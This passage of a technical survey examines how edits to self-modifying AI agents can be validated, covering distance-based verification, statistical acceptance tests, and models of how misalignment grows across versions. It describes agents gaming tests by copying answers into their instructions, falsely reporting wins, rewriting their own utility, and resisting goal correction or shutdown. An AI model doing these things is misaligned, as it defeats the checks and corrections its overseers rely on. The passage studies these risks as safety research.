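Scrivens's proposed escape is to verify one agent thoroughly and accept only edits that stay close to it. Suppose a controller with parameters θ₀ steers a robot past obstacles on a fixed list of journeys, and never comes closer to an obstacle than a distance m, the safety margin. Suppose also that changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most L · d. A number L with this property is a Lipschitz constant. If

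d < m/L,

the path shifts by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The validator therefore accepts an edit exactly when the new parameters lie inside a ball of radius m/L around θ₀. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, as in one of the experiments, the radius is 0.0073. The check takes a fraction of a millisecond and never accepts an unsafe edit, provided that L is correct and the robot keeps to the listed journeys.

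Other researchers have extended this idea to more flexible regions. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest region around a model in which every setting of the parameters meets a stated requirement. If an update lands outside the region, they move it back inside instead of rejecting it. In tests on image recognition, hate-speech classification and adaptation to new languages, their method matched or beat the usual methods for preserving earlier performance. The requirement concerns an average over all possible data, which they can only estimate from a sample, so the guarantee has a known probability of failure. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses such regions for reinforcement learning and clips each parameter back into its permitted range after every update. A model that has to preserve its performance on several tasks must stay where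 their regions intersect, and each new task can only shrink that intersection.

With the ball rule, the δₙ sum to zero. If each edit is a fresh random change to θ₀, the true acceptance rate is a positive constant, so its sum over endless modifications is infinite. But every accepted agent lies within the same small ball, so infinitely many acceptances may bring little progress. When Scrivens let a controller improve as much as it could inside one ball, its performance score rose by about 3%.

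Chaining makes further progress possible. When the agent nears the edge of the ball, the developer verifies it again, recalculates m and L, and draws a new ball around it. The guarantee then depends on every verification. If each has some chance of error, the sum of those chances must also be finite, which is the original problem with fewer steps.

### The overlap assumption does the work

The impossibility theorem does not apply to the ball rule because the theorem assumes that safe and unsafe edits overlap, so that every region containing some share of the safe edits also contains some share of the unsafe ones. The ball contains no unsafe edits, so ρ is infinite there and the constant C does not exist. Calling the rule verification instead of classification would not be enough to exempt it, since the theorem covers any rule that answers yes or no.

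Scrivens nevertheless states both the limit on classifiers and the success of the ball under the same overlap assumption. The two results cannot both hold, because the assumption implies that a ball containing no unsafe edits contains no safe ones either.

In these experiments, the assumption fails for any validator that sees all the parameters, because a fixed test decides whether each setting of the parameters is safe, and no setting is both safe and unsafe. A classifier with access to all the parameters may still fail because the boundary is hard to learn, but the theorem doesn't explain that failure. Scrivens lists perfectly separable edits as an exception, but the exception covers the main theoretical setting, not just an unusual case.

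Overlap is realistic when the validator receives only a summary of the edit. Suppose two changes to a harness both raise its pass rate to 54%, but one leaks data in a situation the benchmark doesn't test. No rule based on the pass rate can tell them apart, and requiring a higher pass rate may not help. The theorem's limit applies here, but not to a validator that reads the code and confirms that a fixed wrapper still blocks outside addresses, because that validator has different evidence.

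The overlap would also have to persist. A validator that gathers more evidence over time can satisfy both conditions, even with Gaussian scores. Suppose each test of an edit gives a score with separation 1 and the random errors of repeated tests are independent. The average of k tests then has a separation of √k. To accept half of all safe edits and keep the false acceptance rates within the 0.05 schedule, the validator needs about 4 tests for the first edit, 30 for the thousandth and 57 for the millionth, so the number of tests grows slowly. But repetition removes only random error, and a benchmark that never reaches the dangerous situation will miss the leak however many times it is run.

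### Tests on small controllers

Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The edits randomly changed all the parameters, and about 19% of them left a safe controller safe. Three of the classifiers were built for this task and judged 500 edits each. The first, a fixed network, accepted 37% of unsafe edits and 42% of safe ones. The second, a version retrained on new data, rejected every edit after step 42. The third combined a hand-designed safety function with a learned boundary and accepted 9% of unsafe edits but only 5% of safe ones.

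The other fifteen were standard methods that took various descriptions of the edits as input. One was a deep network that classified every training example correctly. On new edits, its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true acceptance rates to 66, so it had mostly memorised the training examples.

These results show that the classifiers were poor at this task, but they provide much less evidence about the theorem. The fifteen standard classifiers kept the same cut-off, so their error rates stayed roughly constant, and any constant positive error rate adds up to infinite total risk over endless modifications. Even a classifier that accepted one unsafe edit in a billion would have failed. In a separate test on artificial data with separation 2, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe edits and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and Scrivens counts this as the same kind of failure.

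The ball rule accepted all 500 of its edits without an error, but those edits were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers classified. The rule accepts fewer than one in a million edits of the larger size. The 500 accepted edits also cannot have been applied one after another, because random edits of their size would typically move the controller out of the ball by the third step.

Chaining gave mixed results. In the obstacle task, ten successive balls improved the controller by about 10%, while the safety margin in the reported run fell from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated robot arm, both the reward and the margin rose. A higher reward would be expected to raise the margin, because "safe" in that task meant a reward above −20, though Scrivens finds the result remarkable. When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the arm's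 controller almost stopped changing. If the radii keep shrinking fast enough, even an endless chain of balls covers only a finite distance.

One of the five runs with added obstacles also produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. A correct Lipschitz constant would have made these impossible. Scrivens had estimated the constant by trying random changes and multiplying the steepest response by 2.5.

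For small networks, Scrivens also calculates constants described as provable. With 17,408 parameters, the calculated constant is 6,533 and the estimated one is 8.5, so the provable ball's radius is about 770 times smaller.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Qwen

The two language-model experiments use LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, LoRA added 147,456 trainable values. Scrivens defined "safe" as keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below 32.6. It started at 16.3. This tests competence, and a model that predicts text well can still write dangerous instructions.

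All 50 random edits inside the ball met the limit, and 8 of 100 outside it did not. The formula gives a radius of m/L, which was about 97 because the estimated L was 0.168. Scrivens instead capped the radius at half the length of the parameter vector, which was 2.53. The experiment therefore supports the cap but provides little evidence about the formula. If any of the 8 unsafe edits was less than 97 from the centre, the estimate of L was too low.

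Such estimates are likely to be too low. Scrivens tried 100 random directions and multiplied the steepest slope by 5. In a space with 147,456 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one. If perplexity changed at a constant rate in a single direction, the largest of 100 random slopes would typically be about 1/140 of the true maximum, and multiplying by 5 would still leave the estimate 28 times too small. Training also follows the slope of its own objective rather than moving in random directions.

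Studies of fine-tuned language models suggest the same. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that aligned models, which are trained to refuse harmful requests, stay safe under small random changes to their weights, but that beyond a certain distance their safety drops almost all at once. Because safety is flat up to that distance, its slope there does not show how close the drop is. *AsFT* (2025) adds that the safe distance is much shorter in harmful directions than in the direction in which alignment training moved the weights.

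The larger experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. Of these, 158 stayed inside the ball and were accepted without a prompt check, as intended, which avoided 79% of the checks. The other 42 fell outside, and each triggered a check with ten adversarial prompts. The model passed every time, so each of these steps became the centre of a new ball. In total, the model moved 234 times the radius of one ball. Scrivens reports no detected safety violations, but this is not evidence that the 158 steps inside the ball were safe, because they were never tested with the prompts.

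Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts from five categories of attack. The system accepted 151 steps because they stayed inside the ball, and the model failed 20 of the 49 prompt checks. At the end it failed the safety standard with a score of 0.98, or 49 of the 50 prompts. If the system had undone every rejected step, the final model would either have passed the check or been inside a ball around a model that had. So either a ball contained an unsafe model, a rejected step stayed in place, or the check can give different results for the same model. Scrivens concludes instead that the guarantee does not depend on which check is used.

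A deeper problem is that the score is a share of prompts, so it jumps whenever an answer flips from refusal to compliance, and no finite Lipschitz constant can limit it. To apply the method properly, a developer would need a safety measure that changes smoothly with the weights and a proven limit on how fast it changes. Scrivens agrees that computing a proven constant for a large language model is the main open problem, and says that the ten-prompt check validates the mechanism, not the safety of a product.

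### What the two sums leave out

The expected number of unsafe acceptances is Σ πₙδₙ, where πₙ is the share of proposals at edit n that are unsafe and δₙ is the chance that the validator accepts an unsafe one. If one proposal in a thousand is unsafe and the developer will accept a total risk of 5%, the δₙ can add up to 50, compared with 0.05 if every proposal were unsafe. Over a million edits with separation 1, this raises the number of safe edits the best validator can accept from 7.6 to about 1,900. If πₙ falls as 1/n², the total risk stays finite even if the validator's error rate is constant.

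Tian and Ramdas exploit the same gap in hypothesis testing. Only tests of false claims can produce false discoveries, so their adaptive method uses earlier results to estimate how much of the budget is actually in use. It makes many more true discoveries than a fixed schedule, but it requires tests that are independent or depend only on recent tests. An agent's successive edits to itself could easily violate that requirement. The proposer may also learn which unsafe edits pass, and then both πₙ and δₙ rise.

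A finite sum of false-acceptance rates can still be large. For example, rates of 0.5 for the first million edits, followed by a rapid decline, satisfy Scrivens's first condition. The condition ensures, with probability 1, that only finitely many false acceptances occur, but one is enough for an irreversible failure. Scrivens says that a finite sum guarantees some positive chance of never accepting an unsafe edit. This is true if the errors are independent and no single rate equals 1, but the chance may be small. If every proposal is unsafe, a sum of 5 made up of many tiny rates leaves only a 0.7% chance of no failure. Protecting the system therefore requires a small risk budget, such as the 0.05 in the earlier schedule.

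The second sum has a similar weakness, because it counts safe edits regardless of what they achieve. A validator that accepted only changes to the comments in a program would satisfy both conditions and never improve anything. Yet a single edit can matter a great deal. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a small model whose accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20% to 70% after it adopted one strategy it had proposed itself. If the 87 accepted edits included a few like that, they could improve the system far more than 500,000 steps inside a tiny ball.

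## Statistical tests as the validator

A validator can reject more unsafe edits without rejecting more safe ones if it gathers more evidence about each edit. It usually does this by running the old and new versions of the agent on a sample of tasks and comparing their scores. Statistical theorems bound the error in that comparison, but only if the sample resembles the tasks the agent will face later and the agent hasn't adapted to the sample.

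### How edits can outgrow the data

A flexible enough agent can fit any sample by accident. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) works out how much flexibility an agent can gain by editing itself before guarantees about learning fail. The paper measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a class of yes-or-no predictors, this is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

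In their example, an agent classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A straight line, which has degree 1, can label two points in all four ways. It can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because it crosses zero only once, so the VC dimension is 2. A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times and can take any values at d+1 points, so the VC dimension is d+1. If the agent can raise the degree whenever that improves its score on its data, it may fit noise. For 20 points labelled by coin tosses, a polynomial of degree 19 can label all of them correctly, but it will do no better than chance on new points.

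A set of predictors is learnable in the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough whatever the source of the data. Wang and colleagues prove that the set of all predictors an agent can reach through its edits is PAC learnable if and only if the set has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives an accurate error estimate for every predictor in the set at once. If it is infinite, then for any sample size n there are 2n inputs that the predictors in the set can label in every possible way, so the labels of n of them give no information about the labels of the rest.

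The condition applies to the whole reachable set, not to each version of the agent separately. For example, a class that contains a single polynomial has VC dimension 0, but the union of all such classes has infinite VC dimension.

Learning is still possible beyond this boundary. In the polynomial example, a method that penalises high degrees can learn any particular rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the rule's degree, which nobody knows in advance. A finite edit space never crosses the boundary. A harness of up to 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has about 2^8000 versions, so with a fixed model its VC dimension is at most 8,000. The practical concern is the amount of test data that a capacity of this size requires.

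### Two rules called "Two-Gate"

Wang and colleagues propose a rule called Two-Gate. One gate is a capacity cap, which rejects any edit that takes the agent outside a family of predictors chosen in advance. The other is a validation margin. Let ε be the largest gap between measured and true error for any predictor in the family. The old version's measured error may be too high by ε and the new version's too low by ε, so an apparent improvement of 2ε may be no improvement. The rule therefore accepts an edit only if the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, which guarantees that the true error falls by at least τ.

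Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test cases needed. For the average of n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the chance of an error above t in a given direction is at most exp(−2nt²). With a union bound over all 2^8000 harnesses, a developer needs about 28 million cases for ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence. The developer can reuse these cases for any number of edits, because the bound covers every permitted harness, even one the proposer wrote after studying the test. A harness of a thousand characters is too short to store the answers to 28 million cases. The developer must fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the test data, and the agent must not be able to change the rule.

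The margin also limits the number of accepted edits. If the initial error is 0.30, the lowest reachable error is 0.10 and τ is 0.01, the rule can accept at most 20 edits. When the score is bounded and each edit must improve it by a minimum amount, the improvements must eventually end, however good the validator is.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Two-Gate for a different rule. Its gates compare what an edit gains on tasks the agent used to fail with what it changes on tasks the agent used to solve.

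| | Margin and capacity (Wang and colleagues) | Gain and retention (Cai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| First gate | Measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ | Measured gain from failed tasks is at least τ |
| Second gate | New predictors lie in a family fixed in advance | Average change on solved tasks is at most d |
| Test data | One large set, reusable | New data after each accepted edit |
| Guarantee for each accepted edit | Average error falls by at least τ | Average reward rises by at least a calculated margin |

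### Gains on failed tasks against changes on solved ones

Cai and colleagues score each task between 0 and 1 and write J for an agent's average reward over all user tasks. Let Z be the share of runs that the current agent fails. Let L be the average gain on failed tasks multiplied by Z, so that it measures their contribution to the overall average. If the average change on solved tasks, counting gains and losses alike, is at most d, then

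J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z) · d.

Suppose the agent fails 40% of its runs, and an edit raises the average reward on failed tasks by 0.2. Then L is 0.08. If d is 0.05, losses on solved tasks can lower the overall average reward by at most 0.6 · 0.05 = 0.03, so the overall gain is at least 0.05.

The validator estimates these quantities from samples, so it subtracts an allowance for sampling error and accepts an edit only if the remaining guaranteed gain, Δ, is positive. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most β, then by the union bound the total improvement is at least the sum of the accepted edits' Δs, with probability at least 1 − β. For example, ten accepted edits with a Δ of 0.01 each give a total improvement of at least 0.10 with that probability.

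The rule has a performance ceiling. Writing ε for the combined sampling error, it can accept an edit only while

J(old) < 1 − (1 − Z) · d − ε.

If each task is scored pass or fail and d is 0.05, the ceiling is a pass rate of 95.2% even with perfect measurement. With ε = 0.03, it falls to 92.4%. Above the ceiling, even an edit that fixed every remaining failure would gain too little to offset the loss the rule assumes on solved tasks.

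Cai and colleagues raise the ceiling with a second rule that subtracts the losses it measures instead of the maximum permitted. This requires precise measurement, so in the case they analyse, the number of test tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly as 1/u², where u is the gap between the agent's reward and a perfect score. Halving the gap therefore multiplies total runs by about 16. They also prove that in the worst case, the amount of testing any validation procedure needs grows at least as fast as 1/u.

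The retention gate is especially sensitive to noise because it uses absolute changes. Suppose the old and new versions both pass a task half the time. With one run each, their results differ half the time, so the measured change averages 0.5 even though the true pass rate is the same. With three runs each, it still averages 0.31. Such errors make the validator reject harmless edits rather than accept bad ones.

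An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows how many useful edits a cautious rule can miss. The agent attempted 288 edits, and separate tests suggested that about a third of the results met a target for gain and retention. The validator, which had 48 tasks for each comparison, accepted only two edits. Cai and colleagues later retested one rejected edit and found strong evidence that it improved the average reward by at least 0.055 on the fixed set of test tasks. The original estimate of its gain on failed tasks had been well above the target, but with only 48 tasks the estimate was too uncertain for the validator to accept the edit.

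### Why a reused test set stops working

Suppose 1,000 candidates answer 100 yes-or-no questions by guessing. The best will typically get about 66 right. For a single candidate chosen in advance, the chance of scoring 66 or more is at most 0.6% by Hoeffding's inequality. This bound doesn't apply to the winner, because the developer chose the winner by its score on those questions. A self-modifying agent selects this way in every round, and it may also use the failures it has seen to write the next edit.

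*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect on small language models that edited their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. Under the usual rule, the agents kept any edit that raised their score on a fixed set of 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, they accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these did not improve accuracy on 120 separate problems. The most fragile agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

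Wang and colleagues' rule allows a large enough test set to be reused because the bound covers the whole edit space. Cai and colleagues instead require new data after each accepted edit, because the old records helped to select the successor and show the previous agent's failures rather than the successor's.

A partial remedy is to draw a new random sample from a large fixed pool for each edit. Wu and colleagues did this for an image classifier, with 25,000 draws per test from a pool of about 50,000 images. The first edit raised accuracy by 11.9 points and passed. The second gained 0.43 points on the development data but lost 0.02 on the new draws, so the system rejected it. Each test is valid for accuracy on the pool, even if some images appear more than once. Its result may not hold for images outside the pool, especially if the classifier has adapted to the pool.

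### Tests that remain valid under constant checking

Choosing when to stop a test causes a similar problem. If a developer checks an ordinary test with a 5% error level after every new case and stops as soon as it passes, a worthless edit is certain to pass eventually. An anytime-valid test keeps its error level however often the developer checks it.

ZayxShawn's test works like a series of bets. The validator runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each remaining problem, bets half its current wealth that the new version will succeed where the old one fails. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The validator accepts the edit if the wealth reaches 20.

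If the new version is no better, the bet is fair at best, so the average wealth can't exceed 1. If the wealth reached 20 more than one time in 20, a bettor who stopped at that point would have an average wealth above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality. By the same reasoning, a target wealth of 1/α gives an error level of α.

Eight wins in a row are enough to pass, while a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins. If the validator uses each of the 40 problems once, an edit must therefore improve the measured score by at least 20 percentage points. When the validator bets half its wealth on each disagreement, that wealth grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of them. An edit that wins 55% is a real improvement but will probably fail, however many cases the validator collects. Wu and colleagues avoid this by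 dividing the initial wealth among several bets of different sizes.

In ZayxShawn's main test, the proposer could remove one deliberately harmful instruction, and its other edits were mostly noise. The betting rule accepted only that improvement in all five runs of each of the two larger models, while the usual rule had false acceptance rates of 30% and 42%. This is encouraging, but five acceptances without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%. The improvement was also very large, and the betting rule can detect little besides very large improvements.

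The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so among 100 worthless edits, the rule may accept five on average. The limit also holds only if a worthless edit has no advantage on the test problems. An edit that copied the answers to the 40 problems into the agent's instructions would win almost every disagreement and pass without making the agent any better at mathematics. ZayxShawn accepts that the theorem doesn't cover this kind of adaptation and treats it as a question for experiments.

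### Error allowances for a whole run

To control the risk of a false acceptance across the whole run, Wu and colleagues give each test a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget, as in the schedules described earlier. In simulations where the true effect of each edit was known, between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs included a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test had the same 5% level. The difference came almost entirely from edits with no effect. Shrinking the shares prevented hardly any harmful edits in these simulations, and it reduced the number of useful edits accepted.

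Sengupta's architecture, SEA, applies the same idea to an agent that edits its own harness. SEA gives edit k an allowance of

δ₀ / (3.39 · k · ln²(k+1)),

where δ₀ is the total budget. This is one of the slow logarithmic schedules described earlier. Sengupta notes that an obvious choice, with 2 in place of 3.39, would overspend the budget by 69%.

SEA also tries to correct for the possibility that an edit changes the data on which the agent is judged. It runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts from this bound a penalty proportional to the difference between the two sets of rewards. The penalty is large enough only if the developer knows how strongly edits shift the data, which is hard to establish in advance.

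Sengupta calls the combined system "an empirical construct we do not prove safe", because the published guarantees for its parts assume that the agent does not generate its own data and evaluations.

SEA's gate also accepts an edit whose lower limit is slightly below zero, within a set tolerance, so small losses can accumulate even if every test is correct. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work on medical software, where this kind of decline is called bio-creep. SEA's results on real programming tasks provide no evidence about the gate, because Sengupta left it out of those runs to save time.

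### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a gain of 0.02, such as a rise in pass rate from 70% to 72%, and keep the total error over all edits at 0.05. The difference between the two versions on a case lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the chance that a worthless edit shows an average gain of g or more at no more than exp(−ng²/2). Setting this equal to the allowance αₖ for edit k gives

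n = 2 · ln(1/αₖ) / g².

With the shrinking schedule introduced earlier, the first edit needs about 17,500 new cases and the hundredth about 63,500. These numbers are enough only if the observed gain is at least 0.02. A true gain of 0.02 will produce a smaller observed gain about half the time, so the last column shows how many cases give a 95% chance of acceptance.

| Edit | Error allowance | Cases needed if the observed gain is 0.02 | Cases for a 95% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02 |
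|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 17,500 | 65,000 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 40,500 | 105,000 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 63,500 | 140,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000003 | 86,500 | 174,000 |

The number of cases grows slowly with the number of edits, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance, but it grows much faster as the gains shrink. Detecting a gain of 0.002 takes 100 times as many cases, or about 1.75 million for the first edit.

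Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variation, so a test that uses the actual variation can need far fewer cases. If the two versions disagree on 10% of cases, with the new one winning 6% and losing 4%, such a test needs roughly 900 cases to accept the observed gain of 0.02 for the first edit and 5,000 for the hundredth. The exact test that Wu and colleagues used on images has the same advantage because it counts only disagreements.

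The Hoeffding figures imply that testing the first 100 edits on new data takes about 5.4 million cases in total. A developer who knows in advance that there will be 100 edits can give each an equal allowance, which reduces the total to 3.8 million.

Reusing one test set can require even fewer cases if the agent learns only whether each edit passed. A series of 100 verdicts has at most 2^100 possible outcomes, so the proposer's method determines in advance a list of fewer than 2^100 comparisons that could occur. A union bound over that list shows that about 360,000 cases are enough for all 100 edits. The calculation allows the agent to see which edits took effect, but it must not see scores, failed cases or a reviewer's comments. This is a severe restriction for systems such as *Self-Harness*, which improve by studying their failures, although they could study failures on a separate set of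 tasks.

All these figures assume a fixed distribution of tasks. Edits can easily change that distribution, because users bring harder work to a better agent and a new tool lets the agent attempt new kinds of task. Cai and colleagues subtract this drift from the guaranteed gain. If tasks the agent always fails replace 1% of the existing ones, the average reward can fall by 0.01. An agent that gains 0.02 per edit can tolerate this, but to be sure of a net gain, a developer has to know the size of the drift before deployment.

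### From average performance to harm

These theorems bound average performance, not harm. Suppose an edit raises an agent's pass rate by three percentage points but makes it delete a customer's database once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 17,500 cases has an 84% chance of containing no deletion. If one occurs, it counts as one failed task among 17,500, and the edit still passes. Passing it is not a statistical error, because the edit does improve the average. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses, and Cai and colleagues say that their guarantees concern averages.

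A developer who wants to bound harm has to test for it directly. Each trial is then scored 1 if the agent violates the safety constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean score is the probability of a violation. The validator accepts an edit only if the test shows that this probability is below a fixed limit, regardless of the previous version's record. The same risk budget then controls the chance of ever accepting an agent whose violation probability is above the limit.

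The number of trials needed depends on how rare violations must be. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of n trials without a violation is about exp(−n/1,000,000), which falls to 5% at n = 3 million. Certifying a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence therefore takes about three million clean trials. If one violation occurs, the test needs about 4.7 million trials. With the shrinking allowances above, the hundredth edit needs 12.7 million clean trials. An agent that passes could still cause nearly one violation a day if it performs a million tasks a day.

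Penalizing disasters heavily so that an ordinary score reflects severity is usually impractical. If a disaster counts as 1,000 failed tasks, the range of possible score differences between two versions grows by a factor of 1,000, and the number of cases Hoeffding's inequality requires grows by a factor of a million.

Cai and colleagues offer a less demanding protection for small groups of tasks. If the average change is allowed to reach 0.01, an edit could ruin every task in a group that makes up 1% of the solved tasks. They show how to instead limit the average change over the worst-affected 1%, which protects every group of at least that size. Measuring this can take up to 100 times as many cases. This limit helps prevent an agent from failing one kind of customer, but it still permits a disaster that happens once in 100,000 tasks.

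A direct test for harm also needs a detector that recognises every violation and trials that include the dangerous situations. Cai and colleagues prove that if a measured reward differs from what people actually want by at most e, a measured gain of g guarantees a real gain of only g − 2e. For rare harms, e must therefore be very small. If the detector misses one kind of violation, an agent that commits it every day can still pass three million trials.

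Separate safeguards could reduce the number of trials needed. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in at most one task in 1,000, and a filter misses at most one attempt in 1,000, at most one task in a million ends in a violation. Certifying both rates with 95% confidence overall takes about 3,700 trials of each without a failure. The filter must be tested on forbidden actions like those the agent would attempt, and an edit to the agent may change what it attempts. A filter tested on the old agent's attempts would then need new tests, even if nobody had changed the filter.

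## Agents that judge their own modifications: does error grow or shrink?

An agent can act as its own validator. If it can predict what each edit would lead to, it can adopt the edits it prefers, so its own goals determine what it becomes. Safety then depends on whether each version passes its goals on intact and whether small errors shrink or grow from one version to the next.

### When a rational agent keeps its goals

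Everitt and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational agent makes no edit that is harmful by its own standards, if it evaluates edits in the right way. Their agents receive a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step of delay multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets 1 at every step has a total discounted utility of 1/(1−0.9) = 10.

Suppose an agent succeeds at its task in 80% of steps, for an expected total utility of 8. It can replace its utility function with the constant 1, but its successor would then have no reason to work and would sit idle. Whether the agent makes this edit depends on how it calculates value.

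| Type of agent | Utility function that judges the future | Value without the edit | Value with the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | 8 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | The current one, on the assumption that its present way of choosing actions will continue | 8 | 8 | Indifferent, so it may make the edit |
| Realistic | The current one, applied to what the successor will actually do | 8 | 0 | Refuses the edit |

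Designers can easily build an ignorant agent by assuming that its actions affect only the outside world. A hedonistic agent is more dangerous. In the worst case, after the edit it cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility, and it may be hard to stop.

The proof for realistic agents is by induction. If the current version acts optimally by the original utility function, it will not choose a successor that would act worse in some situation that could arise, because that choice would give a lower expected total utility than staying unchanged. Every version therefore acts as well as the original would have. The agent can still make changes that leave its behaviour equally good, such as adopting a faster way of computing the same actions.

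The theorem assumes that edits have no direct effect on the world or on utility, and that the agent knows exactly what each edit will do. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle because the agent has the correct expected values and never has to prove anything about its successor. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A successor may behave badly after an action the agent would never choose, which matters if a hardware fault causes that action.

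Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent will keep whatever goals it started with. If the designers specified the utility function wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to change it. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learns, the agent will want to turn the learning off. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened, because this leaves the utility function unchanged.

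### How a small optimisation error grows

Real agents don't choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak study what happens to the theorem when an agent's choices are only nearly optimal. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its expected total is at most ε below the best possible.

A simple example shows their worst case. Let γ be 0.99, so that the highest possible total utility is 100, and let ε be 0.01. At each step, the agent can do something useful, worth 1, or nothing, worth 0, and then it replaces itself with a new version. The first 917 versions do the useful thing, and all later ones do nothing. Measured from the first step, the lost utility is 100 · 0.99^917, or about 0.0099, so the initial agent counts as an ε-optimiser. Measured from step 918, the loss is 100.

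In general, a loss of δ at step t counts for only δγ^(t−1) at the start. An ε-optimiser can therefore lose as much as

ε / γ^(t−1)

at step t, up to the maximum of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the permitted loss doubles every 69 steps. Better optimisation only postpones the collapse. If ε is 10,000 times smaller, the agent works for 1,833 steps instead of 917. Heavier discounting brings the collapse forward, to step 67 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

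Designers often discount the future only because long-term planning is too hard to compute, and in those cases the collapse is a real loss. If people cared as little about step 918 as the discount factor implies, the agent would have done almost nothing wrong.

The exponential growth also depends on testing the agent only once, at the start. If a validator applied the same standard again at step 2, the loss from there on would be 0.01004, just above the limit, and the second version would fail. An agent that met the standard at every step could never lose more than ε. Tětek and colleagues deliberately leave out such outside correction and describe their result as a reason to study it.

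The limit also applies only to the average loss. With the same numbers, an edit could make the agent permanently worthless after an observation with a probability of one in 10,000, and the agent would still be an ε-optimiser.

Tětek and colleagues also examine perfect optimisers with faulty knowledge. Such an agent's largest possible loss is the same with or without self-modification, because the agent sees no reason to abandon its mistaken beliefs. The table applies the paper's formulas with a correct discount factor of 0.99.

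| Imperfection | Limit on the loss, out of 100 | Does self-modification raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 2 | No |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 99.5 | No |
| Discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 | No |
| Choices worse than optimal by 0.01 in total | 0.01 at step 1, 100 from step 918 | Yes |

A bounded loss can still be very large. Suppose one bad observation destroys all future utility, a risky action has a 2% chance of causing it at each step, and a safe action never causes it. An agent that believes both actions carry a 1% chance is indifferent between them. If it always takes the risky one, it loses about two-thirds of the possible total utility. The wrong discount factor can cause a similarly large loss. An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers seven good steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by endless good ones. Under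 the correct factor, the first plan is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents behave this way. Their model sets a strict limit on the size of each error and leaves out how likely errors of different sizes are, though they suspect that more realistic models would give similar long-run results.

### A model with a critical value

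The simplest model of error across successive versions has one number m for the misalignment of the current version, and gives its successor

m′ = λm + ε.

Here ε is the new error each edit adds. λ is the share of the existing misalignment the successor inherits, and it exceeds 1 if a misaligned agent makes its successor worse than itself. If m starts at 0, the misalignment after n edits is ε(1−λⁿ)/(1−λ), or nε if λ is 1.

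| Edits, with ε = 0.01 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1,378 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 1 | None | None |

If λ is below its critical value of 1, misalignment never exceeds the larger of its starting value and ε/(1−λ), however many edits follow. Von Neumann's circuits need a small enough error rate, but here any fixed ε gives a finite limit if λ is below 1. That limit may still be too high: if the system can tolerate a misalignment of at most 0.2 and ε is 0.01, λ has to be 0.95 or less.

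The results on rational agents fit this model. A perfectly rational agent of the realistic type has λ = 1 and ε = 0, so a fault in its original goals neither grows nor shrinks. In the worst case for ε-optimisers, the loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, so λ is about 1.01 when γ is 0.99. Neither kind of agent repairs its own errors. An agent that did would have λ below 1 and would tend to make successors better aligned than itself.

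### The corrigibility basin

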